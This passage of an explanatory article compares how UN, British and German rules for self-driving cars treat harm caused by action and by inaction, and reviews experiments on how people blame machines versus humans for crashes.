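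The Global Technical Regulation has been in place since June but does not change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin writes that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Transport Canada has kept the option of adjusting the wording. China has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

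Four requirements in these texts concern action and inaction. Comments from early 2026 quote or describe them as drafted, and by May the drafting group had accepted only minor amendments.

**Not causing a collision.** The draft states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". This requirement mainly concerns harm by action and has no exceptions. The Alliance calls it unachievable because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need room to stop. Part of that objection does not apply, since a car hit by a truck while standing at a red light has not caused the collision in any ordinary sense. The point about blocked sensors is stronger, because proofs that cover children hidden behind parked vans assume a maximum speed for the children. The clause contains no such assumption, so read literally it requires more than any theorem guarantees.

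The clause's scope depends largely on what "cause" means, which the Alliance notes can be complicated even according to the text itself. A clarification proposed by SAE would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of every collision during approval testing. If the system "played a role in causation", the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. For collisions after approval, the proposal refers to the law of the country where they happen. A car that had time to brake for someone running a red light but did not brake arguably played a role too. A clause that appears to be about action may therefore also cover some inaction, and how much it covers may vary by country.

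**Avoiding collisions and making them less severe.** This requirement covers both harm by action and harm through inaction, because it applies whoever started the conflict. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists preventing collisions among the outcomes in the draft. If a collision is unavoidable, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity", as quoted by Sidley. The fifth RSS rule leaves this case out. When the woman steps out five metres ahead of the car, the UN clause requires the car to try to soften the impact, and full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 27 km/h. A stricter requirement than "aim to" would be hard to enforce, since someone would have to show which of many possible manoeuvres would have hurt people least.

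The benchmark of matching a competent and careful human driver covers both action and inaction, because such a driver does not run into people and also brakes for other drivers' mistakes. Consumer Reports and the Alliance both complain that the draft does not explain how to measure it. The proposed guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a human driver, assess the system's behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and no approach counts as better than the others. This freedom matters because the result depends heavily on the model driver's reaction time.

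A car can satisfy the first requirement by stopping whenever it is unsure, but the requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably limits that strategy. It covers delays like those Waymo's stalled cars caused in San Francisco, whether they result from action or inaction. It does not require a car to keep out of everyone's way. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) treats joining a road from a ramp or waiting to turn across traffic as acceptable, even though others must adjust their speed. A strictly passively safe car that slowed almost to a halt for every oncoming vehicle would be hard to defend under this requirement.

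An earlier UN rule was closer to RSS. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, prohibits only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (text from the legal database Lexploria). It also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", which is almost the same as the fifth RSS rule. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two models that separate preventable from unpreventable cases in three types of motorway event. The new rules also cover city streets, where there is no comparable model for every situation.

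### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured people, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. This helps a pedestrian hit by the car, but it may not help a passenger hurt when the car failed to move out of a truck's path, because the car must have at least partly caused the accident.

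The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 governs which vehicles may drive themselves. In preparing for it, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The second standard is the closest to what RSS offers. A car could meet it while failing to avoid crashes that other drivers start, as long as those failures did not count as its own fault.

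Parliament chose something close to the first. The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim covers effects that don't appear in a vehicle's own crash record. For example, if human drivers kept swerving round stationary robotaxis and hitting one another, the roads would be less safe even if nobody hit a robotaxi.

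The wording of the statement will determine how much of this a manufacturer has to show. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act itself sets no following distances, reaction times or assumed speeds for children.

Germany added a rule on accident avoidance to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driverless vehicle must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

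This wording applies regardless of who started the conflict or whether the vehicle would have to change course. It gives some support to the view that an empty car should protect a pedestrian even if that dents its bumper, but it does not settle whether a car may swerve towards one person to save two. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had taken a firmer position, concluding that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. D'Amato and colleagues' planner follows much the same principle.

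The German Act also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law. It must stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. In normal driving, this favours stopping even when a human driver would cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. Stopping may block the road, so the ban on breaking traffic law can cause harm through inaction.

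### Safety cases instead of proofs

None of these laws requires a formal guarantee. The UN rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The European Union requires documents showing that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant situations. Manufacturers support such claims with simulations, track tests and road driving, and must monitor the vehicles once they are in service.

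A proof could still be part of the evidence. A manufacturer might use one to show that its planner never drives into a road user who keeps within stated limits, and then use traffic data to show how often people exceed those limits. Regulators would have to examine the traffic evidence at least as carefully as the proof. Consumer Reports worries that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a paper exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. A proof would carry the same risk if the manufacturer chose its assumptions and nobody else checked them.

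### What people blame machines for

In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict standards. Such surveys do not measure whether people object more to a machine that acts wrongly or to one that fails to act. Psychologists have studied this in experiments, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

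In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found that people expect a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway mine train away from four people and onto a side track, where it would kill one. Participants blamed the robot more than the man for not diverting the train. They blamed the man more for diverting it than for doing nothing. A follow-up in 2016 found the same contrast between human and robot when the robot looked mechanical, but not when it looked human. People would presumably judge a driverless car more like the mechanical-looking robot, but these studies did not test judgements of cars.

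In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website made nearly 40 million choices about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. On the whole, they slightly preferred that the car stay on course rather than swerve, but this was the weakest of the nine preferences the study measured. By comparison, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The participants chose to visit the site, so they did not represent the public of any country.

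"Inaction" means different things in the two studies. The repair robot stands beside the track and has no part in the train's motion, so if it does nothing, it allows the deaths. The driverless car is itself the moving object, so it does harm by action whether it stays on course and hits someone or swerves and hits someone else. The Moral Machine therefore measured how people feel about a change of course, not how they compare doing harm with allowing it. The survey questions also differed, since one study's were partly about blame after the event and the other's were about what the car should do.

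Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, made the outcomes uncertain, which is closer to real traffic. In two experiments with 1,638 participants, a car could either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and both options risked hitting someone. Participants tended to treat staying and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. Learning that someone had been hurt also lowered their opinion of staying less than their opinion of swerving. This default is hardly inaction, because the car brakes as hard as it can. People may like it because it is predictable or because driving instructors teach it.

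The question of acts and omissions also arises when a car shares control with a human, because one driver can correct the other's mistakes. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either could be a person or a machine, and in every case the car killed a pedestrian. The second driver either wrongly overrode a main driver who was on a safe course or failed to override one who was heading for the pedestrian.

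When the intervention was wrong, only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the second driver missed a necessary intervention, both drivers had made mistakes, and participants blamed the machine less than the human. In the missed interventions, unlike the wrong ones, the second driver failed to act and the first driver was also at fault. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, so it does not show that people forgive machines for omissions. In Malle and colleagues' mine scenario, nobody else had made a mistake, which may be why participants blamed the robot so much for failing to act.

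De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, studied crashes in which the autonomous vehicle was not at fault. In three experiments with 2,677 participants, people held the autonomous vehicle's manufacturer more liable than either the manufacturer or the driver of a human-driven car in the same position. The autonomous vehicle attracted more attention, which led participants to think about what it might have done differently to avoid or soften the crash.

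Those participants were sensible to ask whether another trajectory would have prevented the injury, since that determines whether a vehicle allowed harm. But they were biased in asking it mainly about the autonomous vehicle, because the human-driven car could have moved out of the way just as easily.

Public judgement can also depend on who caused the danger. In *Innocence over Utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which a robot or a person could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim. When everyone was equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred it to save two. These results count against the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. The robot had to rescue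 somebody in every case, so the study did not test what people think of a robot that does nothing.

### Why blame does not settle what a vehicle should do

A manufacturer could use such findings to reduce the blame its cars attract, and people might die as a result. In an invented example, a system that can override a human driver has two settings. On the cautious setting, it never intervenes wrongly, but ten people die each year in crashes it could have prevented. On the sensitive setting, two people die each year because it fails to intervene and one because it intervenes wrongly, so this setting saves seven lives a year. If the public reacts as Awad and colleagues' participants did, the machine will get most of the blame for the death from a wrong intervention, and human drivers will get most of the blame for the other deaths. A company that wanted to protect its reputation would therefore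 choose the cautious setting.

Blame also depends on things that should not affect a planner's decisions, such as a machine's appearance. In the follow-up study, the pattern of blame changed when the picture showed a more human-looking robot, although the four miners were in the same danger.

People assign blame after the crash, when they know what happened. The planner at the red light has to choose before it is clear what the truck driver will do, so a bad outcome doesn't show that its choice was wrong given the information it had.

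The experiments are still useful to regulators because they suggest that juries may be too lenient towards a machine that fails to correct a human and too harsh on one that another driver hits. Awad and colleagues concluded that jury verdicts could fail to regulate shared-control cars properly, and that national legislation might have to set the safety standards instead.
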